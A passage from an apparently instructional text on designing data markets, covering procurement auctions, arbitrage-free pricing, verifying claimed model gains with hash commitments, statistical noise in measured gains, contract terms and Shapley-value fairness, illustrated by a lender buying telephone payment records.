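Suppose one seller has a cost of $2 and a variance of 3, a second has a cost of $1 and a variance of 8, and the accuracy weight is 800. If both ask for their true cost, their scores are 6 and 8. The first seller wins and receives 8/3, or about $2.67, for each of 30 records, $80 in total. The expected squared error is 3/30, or 0.1, which adds another $80 to the buyer's loss, for a total of $160. If the buyer could buy from the first seller at cost, its loss would be 2√(800 × 6), or about $138.60. The buyer loses the difference because it doesn't know the seller's cost. More competition reduces this difference. For example,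 a third seller with a score of 6.5 would bring the buyer's loss down to about $144.

Asking for the true cost is each seller's best choice whatever the others do. The first seller wins with any price up to $2.67 and always receives $2.67, for a profit of $20. If it asked for $3, its score would be 9 and it would earn nothing. The second seller could win by asking for 70 cents, but it would then receive only 75 cents for records that cost it $1.

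The same auction works for problems where the error falls more slowly as the buyer adds records. Only the formula for the quantity changes.

### Testing the delivered data

Buyers often don't know the variance and have to ask the sellers for it, which gives sellers a strong reason to understate it. The winner's total payment, √(β × s₂), depends only on the runner-up, while the number of records it must deliver is proportional to the variance it claims. If the first seller claimed a variance of 1.5 instead of 3, it would still receive $80 but deliver only 15 records. Its profit would rise from $20 to $50, and the buyer's loss would rise from $160 to $240.

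Hu and colleagues therefore add a test after delivery. The buyer estimates the variance from the records it has received and pays nothing if the estimate is higher than the seller's claim, though the seller still bears the cost of supplying the records. If the buyer could measure the variance perfectly, sellers would again do best by reporting it honestly, because a seller who understated it would always fail the test, and one who overstated it would have to deliver more records for the same money.

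But an estimate from a limited number of records contains chance errors. The sample variance of honest data exceeds the true variance nearly half the time, so a strict test would reject an honest seller about as often as it accepted one. In the example, the first seller spends $60 on its records. With an even chance of receiving $80, it would lose $20 on average and would do better not to take part. It needs to pass at least 75% of the time to break even.

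The solution is a more lenient test, which subtracts a safety margin from the estimate:

test value = S² − (z/√n) × √(m₄ − S⁴)

S² is the sample variance, and m₄ is the average fourth power of each record's distance from the mean. With z = 1.645, an honest seller fails about 5% of the time when the sample is large, so the first seller can expect a profit of $16.

A lenient test is weak when the purchase is small. If the errors are normally distributed, the test would have only about a one-in-four chance of catching a seller that claimed half its true variance and delivered 15 records. That seller would expect to earn about $30, nearly twice as much as an honest one. If the accuracy weight were 100 times as large, the buyer would purchase ten times as many records, and the test would almost always catch the same lie.

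The theoretical guarantee is also for large purchases. Hu and colleagues prove that in these purchases each seller has a nearly honest strategy that is close to the best it can do, whatever its rivals report. The seller claims a variance slightly above the true one to reduce its risk of failing the test, and raises its price a little to cover the remaining risk. A seller with a cost of $2 and a 5% chance of failing would ask for about $2.11.

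For well-behaved errors, these distortions shrink roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), so they are about a seventh as large in a purchase of 10,000 records as in a purchase of 100. The buyer's loss approaches what it would be with known variances. The theorem limits the gain from lying only relative to the size of the deal, so the gain in dollars could still grow as deals get larger.

The simulations support the case for leniency. In one, ten sellers offered human labels for photographs, and the buyer wanted to know how often people agreed with an image classifier. The sellers differed in how many independent opinions they collected per photograph, from 2 to 10. Without a test, the seller under study earned most by exaggerating as much as possible. Under the lenient test, it earned most by reporting slightly below the truth, and under the strict test, by reporting much further below. More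 kinds of seller also found it worthwhile to take part under the lenient test.

In a second simulation, the ten sellers' data had variances between 10 and 20, and the smallest purchases were about 15, 50 and 158 records. The best claim moved closer to the truth as purchases grew, and faster under the lenient test. In both simulations, every seller except the one under study reported honestly, and that seller could lie about its quality but not its cost, so the results don't show how a market full of strategic sellers would behave.

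A telephone company could not use this auction without changes, because it doesn't know how informative its records are for the lender. Hu and colleagues suggest that such a seller could provide a pilot dataset instead, and the buyer could later test whether the delivered data resemble the pilot.

### Adjusting for what sellers can hide

A buyer that knows roughly how sellers' costs vary can do better, on average, than by paying the runner-up's price. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* gives the rule for the auction that follows the free samples. The buyer chooses the seller with the lowest value of

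believed variance × [c + F(c)/f(c)]

The believed variance is the average variance the buyer expects after seeing the sample. F(c) is the share of sellers with a cost of c or less, and f(c) is the probability density at c. Economists call the part in square brackets the *virtual cost*. The added term reflects the information rent of cheaper sellers, since a seller whose cost is $1 can claim it is $2 if the buyer would accept that.

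Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between $1 and $3. The virtual cost is then 2c − 1. The seller with a cost of $2 and a variance of 3 has a virtual cost of $3 and an index of 9. The seller with a cost of $1 and a variance of 8 has a virtual cost of $1 and an index of 8. The second seller now wins, although the first could provide the same accuracy for less. The buyer accepts this inefficiency because favoring low-cost sellers reduces the profit it must leave them. Apart from a small loss from rounding to whole records, no incentive compatible rule is better for the buyer on average over all possible costs.

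The ten free records in the earlier example cut the believed variance by nearly a third, so the seller could win with a virtual cost 46% higher than before.

The rule requires the buyer to have a good estimate of how costs are distributed. A lender that buys such data once probably doesn't have that estimate and would be safer with the second-score auction, which doesn't require one. A platform that has run hundreds of similar auctions could estimate the distribution from past offers.

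### Bidding for better predictions

A marketplace with many buyers as well as many sellers faces another problem, because a buyer can't sensibly bid for a dataset without knowing how much the data would improve its model. In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) let buyers bid for accuracy instead. For example, a logistics company may not know which shops' visitor counts would help it forecast demand, but it can say that each percentage point of accuracy is worth $1,000.

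An ordinary auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, would also waste data that cost nothing to copy. If the same records were worth $120,000, $60,000 and $30,000 to three lenders, the auction would sell one copy for $60,000 and leave the other two lenders without the data.

In the marketplace, buyers arrive one at a time.

1. The marketplace sets a price per unit of accuracy before it sees the next buyer's bid.
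2. The buyer submits its labels and a bid.
3. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the marketplace trains a model on the features as they are. If the bid is lower, the marketplace first adds random noise to them or hides some of the values, and it does more of this the further the bid falls short.
4. The buyer receives the predictions, never the features, and pays according to the gain.
5. The marketplace divides the money among the sellers and adjusts its price.

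If G(b) is the gain the buyer gets by bidding b, the payment is

payment = b × G(b) − ∫₀ᵇ G(z) dz

In effect, the marketplace sells accuracy in small increments and charges for each one the lowest bid that would have obtained it. A buyer that bids its true utility rate gets every increment priced below that rate and none priced above it, which is exactly what it wants. This works whenever a higher bid never leads to worse predictions.

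Suppose the marketplace's price is $20,000 per point, the full features add six points, and the gain falls in proportion to the bid. A smaller lender with a utility rate of $10,000 would get these results.

| Bid per point | Gain | Worth to the lender | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1.5 points | $15,000 | $3,750 | $11,250 |
| $10,000 | 3 points | $30,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
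| $15,000 | 4.5 points | $45,000 | $33,750 | $11,250 |
| $20,000 | 6 points | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |

A larger lender with a rate of $20,000 would bid that amount, pay $60,000 and keep the same.

Because of the noise, the smaller lender misses three points worth $30,000 to it, although supplying them would cost nothing. If the marketplace instead sold clean features at $10,000 per point to anyone who bid at least that much, both lenders would get all six points and pay $60,000 each. The marketplace's revenue would be $120,000 instead of $75,000.

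Agarwal and colleagues note that a single take-it-or-leave-it price is best when buyers differ only in how much they value accuracy, but may not be when buyers need different features. They leave open how best to degrade the data. A later paper, *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (2025), uses a simple cutoff. A buyer bids separately for each group it wants predictions about, and the marketplace uses either all its samples for that group or none.

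The marketplace adjusts its price using a learning rule that gives more weight to prices that would have earned more from past buyers. Over a long series of buyers, average revenue approaches what the best fixed price would have earned. The marketplace uses one price for everything because learning a separate price for each of many features would take too long.

The design leaves out some of the difficulties in the telephone company's decision. It assumes that sellers have no costs or privacy concerns, and so no reserve prices. It also assumes that buyers submit their real labels, and it ignores any loss a buyer suffers when a competitor gets the same predictions.

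Ren, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *TripleWin*, do include sellers' costs. Their market sets the price of data and the price of the finished model together. The model's price covers the producer's costs, its payments for data and a profit margin, while each data seller receives its basic cost plus a share of the revenue. Suppose that one model uses one dataset, the basic costs are $10 for the model and $8 for the data, the margin is 25%, and half of the model's price counts as revenue to share. The two prices then have to satisfy

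model price = 10 + 1.25 × data price

data price = 8 + (0.5/1.25) × model price

which gives $40 for the model and $24 for the data. Ren and colleagues prove that repeated adjustment always leads to a single set of prices like this one. But those prices come from costs, margins and sharing rules, not from what the model is worth to the buyer. A buyer that would pay $35 would be turned away, although the basic costs come to only $18.

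### Buyers who combine cheap versions

A seller can post a menu with several versions of its data at different prices instead of asking for bids. *How to Sell High-Dimensional Data Optimally* (2025) breaks this into designing the products, estimating what buyers would pay for them, and choosing which to offer at what prices. The products can include features for prediction.

The best prices are hard to find even with one seller. *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller of several datasets, whose buyers have limited budgets and can buy any fraction of each dataset. If the price must be proportional to the fraction bought, no fast method can always get arbitrarily close to the highest possible revenue unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The paper gives a method that guarantees at least 63%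 of that revenue.

Surprisingly, the best prices are easier to find when the seller has more freedom in setting them. *Non-Linear Pricing Restores Tractability for a Data Seller* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) lets the price per record rise as a buyer takes more of a dataset, and finds the best prices with a standard optimization method. Suppose nine small lenders each value the full dataset at $1,100 and have a budget of $900, while a large lender values it at $90,000 and has a budget of $9,000. With a constant price per record, the seller can earn at most $9,200. If the seller charges $900 for the first 90% of the records and $8,100 for the last 10%, each small lender buys the first part, the large lender buys both, and the seller earns $17,100.

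This example is designed to make the difference large. In a test with California housing data divided into four datasets, flexible prices earned at most 10% more than constant ones, a small gain for a more complicated price list. Both models also assume that the values of different datasets add up, which isn't true of payment history and location.

A buyer can't avoid the rising prices here by opening two accounts and buying the cheap part twice, because both accounts would receive the same records. Buying twice can work if the seller makes its cheap version by adding noise. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing*, give the example of a sales forecast that costs $500 with a noise variance of 1 and $200 with a variance of 2. If the noise is independent, a buyer can get a variance of 1 for $400 by buying the cheap version twice and averaging the results.

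A menu is *arbitrage-free* if no buyer can do better by combining products than by buying the one intended for it. For noisy versions of one model, earlier research reduced this to two conditions on the price p(x), where the precision x is one divided by the variance:

p(x₁) ≤ p(x₂) whenever x₁ ≤ x₂

p(x₁ + x₂) ≤ p(x₁) + p(x₂)

Here the cheap version has a precision of 0.5, so the better one can cost no more than $400. A seller could also give every account the same noise, so that a buyer can't reduce it by averaging copies bought through several accounts.

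The same problem affects the marketplace that Agarwal and colleagues designed. The larger lender pays $60,000 for six points, but it could open two accounts and bid $10,000 from each, paying $15,000 for each set of noisy predictions. If averaging the two sets gave it a gain of five points, it would keep $70,000 instead of $60,000. Truthful bidding is therefore best only if each buyer can bid just once, or if all of a buyer's bids lead to the same noise.

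Wu and colleagues show that the two conditions aren't enough when buyers value data for the decisions they improve. Suppose a telephone company sells three years of payment records for $70,000 and any single year for $25,000. Nobody can assemble the full set for less, because three single years cost $75,000. But if two years are worth $105,000 to the lender and all three are worth $120,000, the lender gains $55,000 after paying for two single years and only $50,000 after paying for the full set.

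The older conditions are sufficient if a partial product is useless, as when a lender can't run its screening rule without both income and debt figures for every applicant. In some of these cases, a seller can check its whole price list quickly. For example, if it sells records by income range, a shortest-path algorithm can find any cheaper set of ranges that covers a more expensive range.

Finding the best arbitrage-free menu is computationally hard in general, but Wu and colleagues have a method that finds a nearly optimal one when there are few kinds of buyer and few possible decisions, such as approving or rejecting a loan. A seller can avoid the problem by offering only the complete data at one price. If the data are worth at most ten times as much to one buyer as to another, this earns at least 1/(1 + ln 10), or about 30%, of the best possible revenue. A telephone company with a handful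 of similar customers would probably get much closer to the best possible revenue.

### Where auctions fail

With a single seller, there is no runner-up to set the price, so Hu and colleagues use a fixed maximum score. This amounts to a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which means the lender is bargaining again. The lender loses the deal if it sets the maximum too low and overpays if it sets the maximum too high.

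Auctions also work badly for features that are useful only in combination. Suppose one company has the amounts billed, another has the amounts paid, and the two together are worth $120,000 to the lender. An auction that scores each company separately would buy from neither. If the lender scores the pair instead, the usual rule for encouraging honest prices pays each company the value of the pair minus the other company's cost. If each has a cost of $10,000, each would receive $110,000, so the lender would pay $220,000 for records worth $120,000. The lender would do better to ask the two companies for a joint offer, or to bargain with both.

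A lender that doesn't know its own utility rate can choose the wrong seller or bid the wrong amount. In the auction between the telephone company and the electricity supplier, a lender that wrongly believed its rate was $15,000 per point would buy the electricity records for $23,000. It would keep $57,000 instead of $60,000, a small loss because the two offers were close. The mistake can cost much more in a marketplace for predictions. A lender that bids $20,000 per point when its true rate is $5,000 would pay $60,000 for six points worth $30,000.

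## Checking the result that sets the payment

Paying by results gives both firms a reason to distort the result, whether the lender bargains with one company or buys through an auction or a marketplace. The earlier terms set a base payment of $10,000, a rate of $8,000 per point and a cap of $58,000, so the lender saves $8,000 for every point it hides. If the phone records add six points and the lender reports three, it pays $34,000 instead of $58,000.

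Sellers can also cheat, by collecting less data than they promised or misreporting what they collected. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that most earlier work on data marketplaces assumes they do neither. Cui and colleagues likewise assume that both buyers and sellers are honest. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that a buyer could accept a good bundle and report a lower gain than it received, and suggest having a trustworthy third party do the evaluation.

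An outside evaluator would stop the lender from inventing a figure for the gain. But the evaluator can measure only what the firms hand over, so even an honest evaluator may report the gain from the wrong data on the wrong borrowers. It also needs access to both firms' records, which privacy law may forbid, and somebody has to pay it. A marketplace that takes a commission isn't neutral, because it earns more when the gain looks large. Peng and colleagues consider a trusted party unavailable or impractical in many real deals.

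### How each side can distort the gain

A lender can reduce its payment by overstating the accuracy of the model it started with, even if it reports the joint model's accuracy truthfully. If it claims a baseline accuracy of 0.82 instead of 0.80, the joint model's 0.848 looks like a gain of 3.4% instead of 6%, and the payment falls to about $37,300. The lender can get the higher baseline without inventing a figure, by testing its own model on the same borrowers used to train it, which makes almost any model look better than it is.

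The choice of test borrowers also affects the payment. Suppose the records add ten points for long-standing phone customers and two for recent ones, and the lender's borrowers are half of each. A test set with three-quarters recent customers would show a gain of four points instead of six, and the lender would pay $16,000 less. The lender could skew the test set this way without seeing the phone records, because it can guess that its youngest borrowers have short phone histories.

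A lender that leaves after the trials without buying could still save the joint model's predictions for past borrowers and train its own model to imitate them. Under Cui and colleagues' protocol for unknown gains, a telephone company could go through all 100 exploratory rounds with a lender that never buys.

The telephone company can test one dataset and deliver another. Peng and colleagues describe a buyer on a small budget who wants a cheaper, noisy version of a dataset. The seller enters the clean version in the test, so the buyer overestimates what it is getting. Wang and colleagues add that a seller could enter duplicated or hand-picked records, which is easiest when it knows something about the buyer's model and test data. A telephone company that knew which borrowers were in the test could correct their records and leave errors in the rest. If it also knew who had defaulted, it could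 add a few late payments to those customers' histories.

An honest company can produce a false gain by accident. People who can't repay a loan often stop paying their phone bills at about the same time. Phone records from after the loan was granted will therefore "predict" defaults that are already under way, but a new applicant has no such records.

| What goes wrong | How it shows | What to do |
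|---|---|---|
| The lender reports too small a gain | It keeps looking up applicants in records that supposedly add little | Calculate the gain jointly and send the result to both firms |
| The lender overstates its baseline | Its own model does worse on new borrowers than it did in the test | Freeze the baseline beforehand and score both models on the same unseen borrowers |
| The lender picks unhelpful test borrowers | They differ from its other borrowers in age or loan size | Draw them at random after both firms have fixed their data |
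| The lender leaves with what it learned | It asks for many trials and buys nothing | Charge for each trial, and deduct the fees from the final payment |
| The company delivers other data | The gain drops soon after the sale | Fix the data with a commitment before the test, and check the delivery |
| The company tunes its data to the test | The gain is much smaller on borrowers outside the test | Hide the test borrowers and their outcomes until the company has fixed its data |
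| The records include events after the loan | The most recent months account for most of the gain | End each phone history at the date of the loan application |

### Fixing the data with a commitment

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string, such as 256 bits. Changing one digit of the file produces a very different string, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A company that publishes the hash of its records therefore commits itself to those records without showing them. The procedure Peng and colleagues propose would work like this for the phone records.

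1. Before the test, the telephone company calculates the hash of its dataset and publishes it where it can't change it later.
2. The firms enter their data into the secure computation that measures the gain.
3. The secure computation recalculates the hash from the disguised phone records. If it doesn't match the published one, the test stops.
4. After the sale, the lender calculates the hash of the delivered data and compares it with the published one.

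If the firms train jointly without transferring any files, the comparison in step 4 has to be part of the joint training, or an auditor has to make it on the telephone company's computers.

Hashing every record inside a secure computation is slow. A *Merkle tree* lets the lender check a sample instead. With four records, the company hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then hashes h₁ with h₂ to get h₁₂, and h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄. It hashes h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get the root, and publishes only the root.

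If the lender picks the third record, the secure computation calculates h₃ from the data the company entered, and the company supplies h₄ and h₁₂. The lender combines h₃ with h₄, combines the result with h₁₂, and checks whether the final result matches the root. For a million records, the company needs to supply only 20 hashes. The company should add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Without that number, a record such as "three late payments" has so few possible values that the lender could hash them all and see which one gives h₃.

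The lender chooses its sample at random after the company has entered its data. If the company has changed a share α of the blocks of data, a sample of c blocks finds at least one changed block with probability

β = 1 − (1 − α)ᶜ, so c = ln(1 − β) / ln(1 − α)

To have a 99% chance of catching a change to 1% of the blocks, the lender has to check about 458, however large the dataset is. Peng and colleagues report that this takes less than a minute. They also tested a looser check, with a 95% chance of catching a change to 5% of the blocks, which needs about 58 blocks.

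The looser check may not be strict enough for lending. If 1% of borrowers default and the company has learned who they are, it could change only their records. With one borrower per block, a sample of 58 blocks would miss all the changed records more than half the time.

Peng and colleagues timed a test of an already trained logistic regression on 65,536 records. The test took about two seconds with no check on the seller's data, about four seconds with the looser check, and nearly three and a half hours when every record was hashed. To save time, they build the hash from LowMC, a cipher designed for secure computation. It hashed 131 kilobytes in 62 seconds, while the standard SHA-256 took 529 seconds.

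Wang and colleagues object that this faster hash is too weak. A seller would need roughly 2⁶⁴ attempts to find two datasets with the same LowMC hash, compared with 2¹²⁸ for SHA-256, and could then submit one for the test and deliver the other. They use another kind of commitment, which the firms can check without recalculating a hash inside the secure computation. For a 32-megabyte dataset, their check took 2.09 milliseconds, against 3.49 seconds for the sampled LowMC check and 119 seconds for the sampled SHA-256 check. A false dataset has less than one chance in a trillion of passing. The rest of their appraisal takes hours, so the time needed for this check is no longer much of a reason to skip it.

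A commitment proves only that the records are the same, so a telephone company could invent payment histories, commit to them, and pass every check described so far. Peng and colleagues assume that the committed data are correct, because a seller caught with false data would damage its reputation. Payment by results also gives the lender some protection, since histories invented at random wouldn't improve its model.

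The bigger gap is that the commitment covers past borrowers, while the lender wants to decide on new applicants, whose phone records may not exist when the company publishes its hash. The company could maintain its files carefully until the test and neglect them afterward, and the lender would find out only from later results.

Buyers can commit to their data as well. Peng and colleagues call this unrealistic for an occasional buyer with no established place to publish a hash, but in a contract between two firms the lender can send the hash to the telephone company. The hash should cover the lender's labels, features and baseline model. An auditor can later compare the committed labels with the loan accounts. In the protocol of Wang and colleagues, the firms score the old and new models on the same test data inside the secure computation, which prevents the lender from announcing a false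 baseline score. But only the seller has to commit, so the lender could still enter a model or test set that it doesn't really use.

### Telling a real gain from luck

Even if both firms are honest, the measured gain depends partly on which borrowers happen to be in the test. Take the gain of about 0.55% that Cui and colleagues measured on the credit data. Suppose the buyer tests on a fifth of the 30,000 cardholders, 6,000 people, and its own model has an accuracy near 0.80. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that accuracy, is

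√(0.80 × 0.20 / 6,000) ≈ 0.005

A relative gain of 0.55% is a change in accuracy of 0.0044, which is less than the typical error in measuring one model's accuracy. If the firm tested the two models on different people, the typical error in the difference between their accuracies would be about 0.0073.

Testing both models on the same people removes most of this noise. An unusually difficult group of borrowers lowers both scores, and the difference between them hardly changes. Only the people whom one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the result. If d is their share of the test set and n the number of people in it, the standard error of the difference is approximately

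√(d / n)

Suppose the models differ on 300 of the 6,000 people, so d is 5%. The standard error is then 0.0029. A difference of 0.0044 means the new model is right about 163 of the 300 and the old one about 137. A useless bundle would do at least that well about 7% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from certain.

The same formula gives the size of the test. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the firms need about 7.85 × d/δ² people. Here that is about 20,000 people, two-thirds of the dataset. For the lender in the running example, a gain of 0.55% would be worth $11,000, so such a large test might not be worth running.

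Working out the error in dollars is more useful when the gains are larger. Suppose a change of 0.1 percentage points in accuracy moves the payment by $1,000. If the models differ on one borrower in ten and the firms test on 4,000, the standard error is half a percentage point, or $5,000. To halve it, they would need to test on 16,000 borrowers, which is everyone they have in common. They can still do this by *cross-validation*. They split the borrowers into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every group. This means training each model five times.

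A seller that tests many bundles and picks the best will usually overstate that bundle's gain, even if the seller is honest. If 20 useless bundles had independent errors of $5,000, the best result would on average appear to justify paying about $9,300 more than the base payment. The firms should therefore test the chosen bundle again on new borrowers and base the payment on that result. Training also involves random choices, so the firms should agree on the random seeds in advance to prevent either one from repeating the training until it gets a result it likes.

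The floor and the cap turn noise in the test into a bias in the payment. In the middle of the range, errors that raise the payment and errors that lower it cancel out on average. But if the records add nothing, errors can only raise the payment above the $10,000 floor, so with a standard error of $5,000 the lender pays about $2,000 too much on average. If the records add exactly six points, errors can only lower the payment from the $58,000 cap, and the telephone company loses about $2,000 on average.

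This is a weakness in the rule Cui and colleagues recommend, which sets the cap at exactly the payment for the target gain. Raising the cap to $66,000 would cut the telephone company's average loss to little more than $100, but the firms would then have to agree on the six-point target separately. The stopping rule Cui and colleagues use has a similar problem. In one set of tests on the credit data, it required a gain within 0.001 percentage points of the target. With 6,000 test borrowers and d at 5%, the typical error in the gain is about 360 times as large, so the firms could bargain for many rounds over differences due only to chance.

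### Markets that keep records for disputes

Some recent marketplace designs build these checks into their rules. In *FedMark-FM*, Tran-Truong, Le and Nguyen (2026) propose a market for material, such as private document collections, that improves large AI models. Before sellers submit anything, the operator publishes hashes of the test data and the audit rules, but it keeps the test answers secret until the round closes. A ledger records the payment formula, the evidence and each payment, so anyone who disputes a payment can have it recalculated. The operator audits sellers whose value is uncertain, whose behavior looks suspicious or whose payment is close to the budget limit, along with a few chosen at random.

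The market also pays less when a measurement is noisy. By default it deducts three-quarters of the standard error, so a standard error of $5,000 would reduce the payment by $3,750. This gives the seller a reason to want a bigger test and the buyer a reason to want a smaller one, so they should agree on the size before they know the result.

In a trial with 100 sellers, some of them dishonest, the market bought from no dishonest sellers and reached 55.0% accuracy. A rule that paid for volume bought from 12 dishonest sellers and reached 9.2%. But a rule that scored all sellers equally also avoided the dishonest ones and reached 51.7%, so the market's elaborate valuation added only about three percentage points in this trial. Tran-Truong and colleagues promise only that common tricks shouldn't pay better than honesty, because nobody can inspect the private data well enough to guarantee more.

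A buyer can also cheat when choosing between sellers. In *MartDE*, Qian, Wang and colleagues criticize an earlier marketplace, martFL, for letting the buyer see every seller's score and accept or reject sellers as it liked. In their design, each seller decrypts its own score, commits to it and signs its price. The market selects the sellers with the best ratio of score to price, and sellers can verify the selection afterward. The buyer and a separate server run the process together, and they must not collude.

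Qian and colleagues describe checks that compare the score a selected seller reveals with the figures it submitted earlier. These checks catch a seller that changes its figures, but one that gives the same false score throughout might go undetected until the buyer recalculates the score from the purchased model update.

### What to write into the contract

Two firms can get much of this protection from a contract. It should name the baseline model and the date the lender froze it, because otherwise the firms may argue even over an honest improvement to the model. For example, if the lender buys location data elsewhere before the test, payment history will add about four points to its new model instead of five, and the telephone company will lose about $8,000. The contract should also fix the training procedure, the preparation of the data and the source of random numbers in advance, as Wang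 and colleagues do.

*Escrow* protects the telephone company against a lender that won't pay. Before the test, the lender deposits the $58,000 cap with a neutral third party, which pays the telephone company according to the joint result and returns the rest. Escrow doesn't stop either firm from distorting the result, so the telephone company also needs the right to an audit.

Suppose the lender could save $24,000 by hiding three points, and the telephone company audits one deal in five at random. If a lender that is caught owes the $24,000 plus a penalty, the penalty has to exceed $96,000 for lying to be unprofitable on average. Some courts won't enforce a penalty so far above the loss. If the company audited half of its deals, the penalty would only have to exceed $24,000. The auditor should repeat the original calculation on the committed data with the same random seeds. The result will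 then match an honest report almost exactly, whereas a test on new borrowers would differ by chance, and the firms could dispute the difference.

The telephone company can also reserve the right to withdraw if the reported gain is too low. It won't sell payment history for less than $38,000, which corresponds to a gain of 3.5 points on these terms. A lender that gained five points could hide at most 1.5 of them without losing the records, and because it doesn't know the company's minimum, hiding even one point would risk losing them. The clause works only if the lender can't keep using the model without the records.

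The firms can protect the lender against records that get worse after the test by holding part of the payment in escrow until the first new loans have run for a year, then comparing the two models again. The lender will know the outcomes only for applicants it accepted, and it will have used the phone records to choose them. The second comparison will therefore miss much of the benefit of using the records to screen out bad borrowers, so the contract should allow a lower payment only if the gain has clearly collapsed.

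## Judging whether the split is fair

Even when both firms trust the measured gain, one may complain that the split is unfair. People who design data markets use "fair" in at least four senses, and a deal can be fair in one sense but not in another.

### Four meanings of fair

The least demanding test of fairness is that nobody loses by taking part. Han, Pinson and Kazempour design a market around this test in *Trading Data for Wind Power Forecasting* (2021). Each seller states the terms on which it will sell, and the market fits the buyer's forecasting model to minimize the sum of the buyer's losses from errors and its payments for data. The buyer could always leave out the sellers' features, so this sum can't exceed what its losses would be without them, at least on the data used to fit the model. But almost any deal passes this test. If supplying records worth $120,000 to the buyer costs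 the telephone company $10,000, any price between the two leaves both firms no worse off.

Fairness can also mean paying sellers according to their contribution. A seller whose features improve the model more should receive more, and one whose features add nothing should receive nothing. This definition is most useful for dividing a payment among several sellers.

Fairness can also mean that both sides gain equally from the deal, as they do under the Nash solution if they value money in the same way. The fair price in the example would then be $65,000, which would leave each firm $55,000 better off. That gain might be trivial to a bank but equal to a year's profit for a small data supplier. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists alternatives for such cases, including *max-min fairness*, which makes the least satisfied party as satisfied as possible.

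People may call a deal fair if the risk falls on those able to bear it. A small supplier with one customer might reasonably prefer a modest fixed price to half of an uncertain gain, even if that half is worth more on average.

### Before and after the gain is known

Suppose again that the phone records are equally likely to add six points or none, and that supplying them costs nothing. Each cell shows the lender's result first and the telephone company's second.

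| Contract | Expected when they sign | If the gain is six points | If the gain is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $30,000 | $30,000 / $30,000 | $90,000 / $30,000 | −$30,000 / $30,000 |
| Fixed price of $60,000 | $0 / $60,000 | $60,000 / $60,000 | −$60,000 / $60,000 |
| Half of the value | $30,000 / $30,000 | $60,000 / $60,000 | $0 / $0 |

A price of $30,000 splits the expected gain equally, but the two firms always end up with unequal amounts. A price of $60,000 gives the telephone company the whole expected gain, yet if the records turn out well, the two firms end up with the same amount and the deal looks fair.

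Half of the value passes both tests here, but if the company had to pay to prepare the records, that share would no longer guarantee that nobody loses.

When both firms know equally little, it makes sense to judge the contract by what they expected. A lender that pays $30,000 for records that turn out to be useless has been unlucky, but the telephone company has not wronged it. This reasoning fails if one side knew more. If the lender had secretly tested the records and found a gain of six points, the split at $30,000 would have been unequal from the start.

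### The Shapley value

The usual way to make pay follow contribution is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory. Imagine the participants joining a project one at a time. Each receives credit for the value it adds when it joins, and the Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If v(S) is the value that a group S can produce and n is the number of participants, participant i receives

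φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include i. As Zhang and colleagues explain, this is the only rule that meets four conditions, or *axioms*:

- **Balance.** The shares add up to the whole value.
- **Symmetry.** Participants who always add the same amount receive the same share.
- **Additivity.** A participant's share of two tasks together is the sum of its shares of each.
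- **Zero element.** A participant that never adds anything receives nothing.

In this example, the two bundles are the participants. If payment history joins first, it adds $100,000 and location adds another $20,000. If location joins first, it adds $40,000 and payment history adds another $80,000. Averaging over the two orders credits payment history with $90,000 and location with $30,000.

This calculation credits the entire $120,000 to the data and nothing to the lender, so it can only show how to divide whatever the lender pays. If the lender paid $60,000, $45,000 would go to payment history and $15,000 to location.

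The lender also contributes, because the records would earn nothing here without its labels and loan business. Suppose the lender counts as a participant and each bundle belongs to a different company. The three participants can then be ordered in six ways.

| Order of joining | Lender adds | Payment history adds | Location adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, payment history, location | $0 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
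| Lender, location, payment history | $0 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Payment history, lender, location | $100,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Payment history, location, lender | $120,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Location, lender, payment history | $40,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
| Location, payment history, lender | $120,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Average | $63,333 | $43,333 | $13,333 |

If one telephone company owns both bundles, only two participants remain. Neither can earn anything without the other, so each receives $60,000.

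The sellers' total rises from $56,667 to $60,000 when they merge, even though the records and the gain stay the same. Payment history and location can partly replace each other, so a lender that can't agree with one of two separate owners still gets much of the value from the other, but a single owner can withhold both.

The effect reverses when features are useful only together. If one company has the amounts billed, another has the amounts paid, and the pair is worth $120,000, the lender and the two companies each receive $40,000. If the two companies merged, their total would fall from $80,000 to $60,000, because they would have one veto over the deal instead of two.

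The Shapley value therefore rewards bargaining power as well as useful data. A merger changes the fair price, which will seem odd to someone who thinks pay should depend only on how much the records improve the model, but is expected if pay should also reflect what each owner could withhold.

Other rules from game theory give different answers. A split is in the *core* if no group could earn more by leaving the others out. An equal three-way split between the lender and the owners of payment history and location fails this test, because the lender and the owner of payment history would together receive $80,000 but could earn $100,000 without location. The Shapley split passes, but so does a split that gives the lender everything. The *nucleolus* is the split that maximizes the smallest gain any group gets over what it could earn on its own. It gives the lender $70,000, the owner of payment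 history $40,000 and the owner of location $10,000.

### Paying for the error that features remove

A *regression market* applies the Shapley value to prediction. In the design by Pinson, Han and Kazempour (2021), in *Regression Markets and Application to Energy Forecasting*, a buyer posts a prediction task and says how much it will pay for each unit of error removed. Sellers submit features, and a platform fits the model with and without them. Each seller receives

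payment = T × w × (L₀ − L) × s

where T is the number of data points, w is the buyer's price per unit of error, L₀ and L are the errors without and with the sellers' features, and s is the seller's Shapley share. The buyer pays once for the improvement on the past data that trained the model, and again for the improvement in forecasts on new data.

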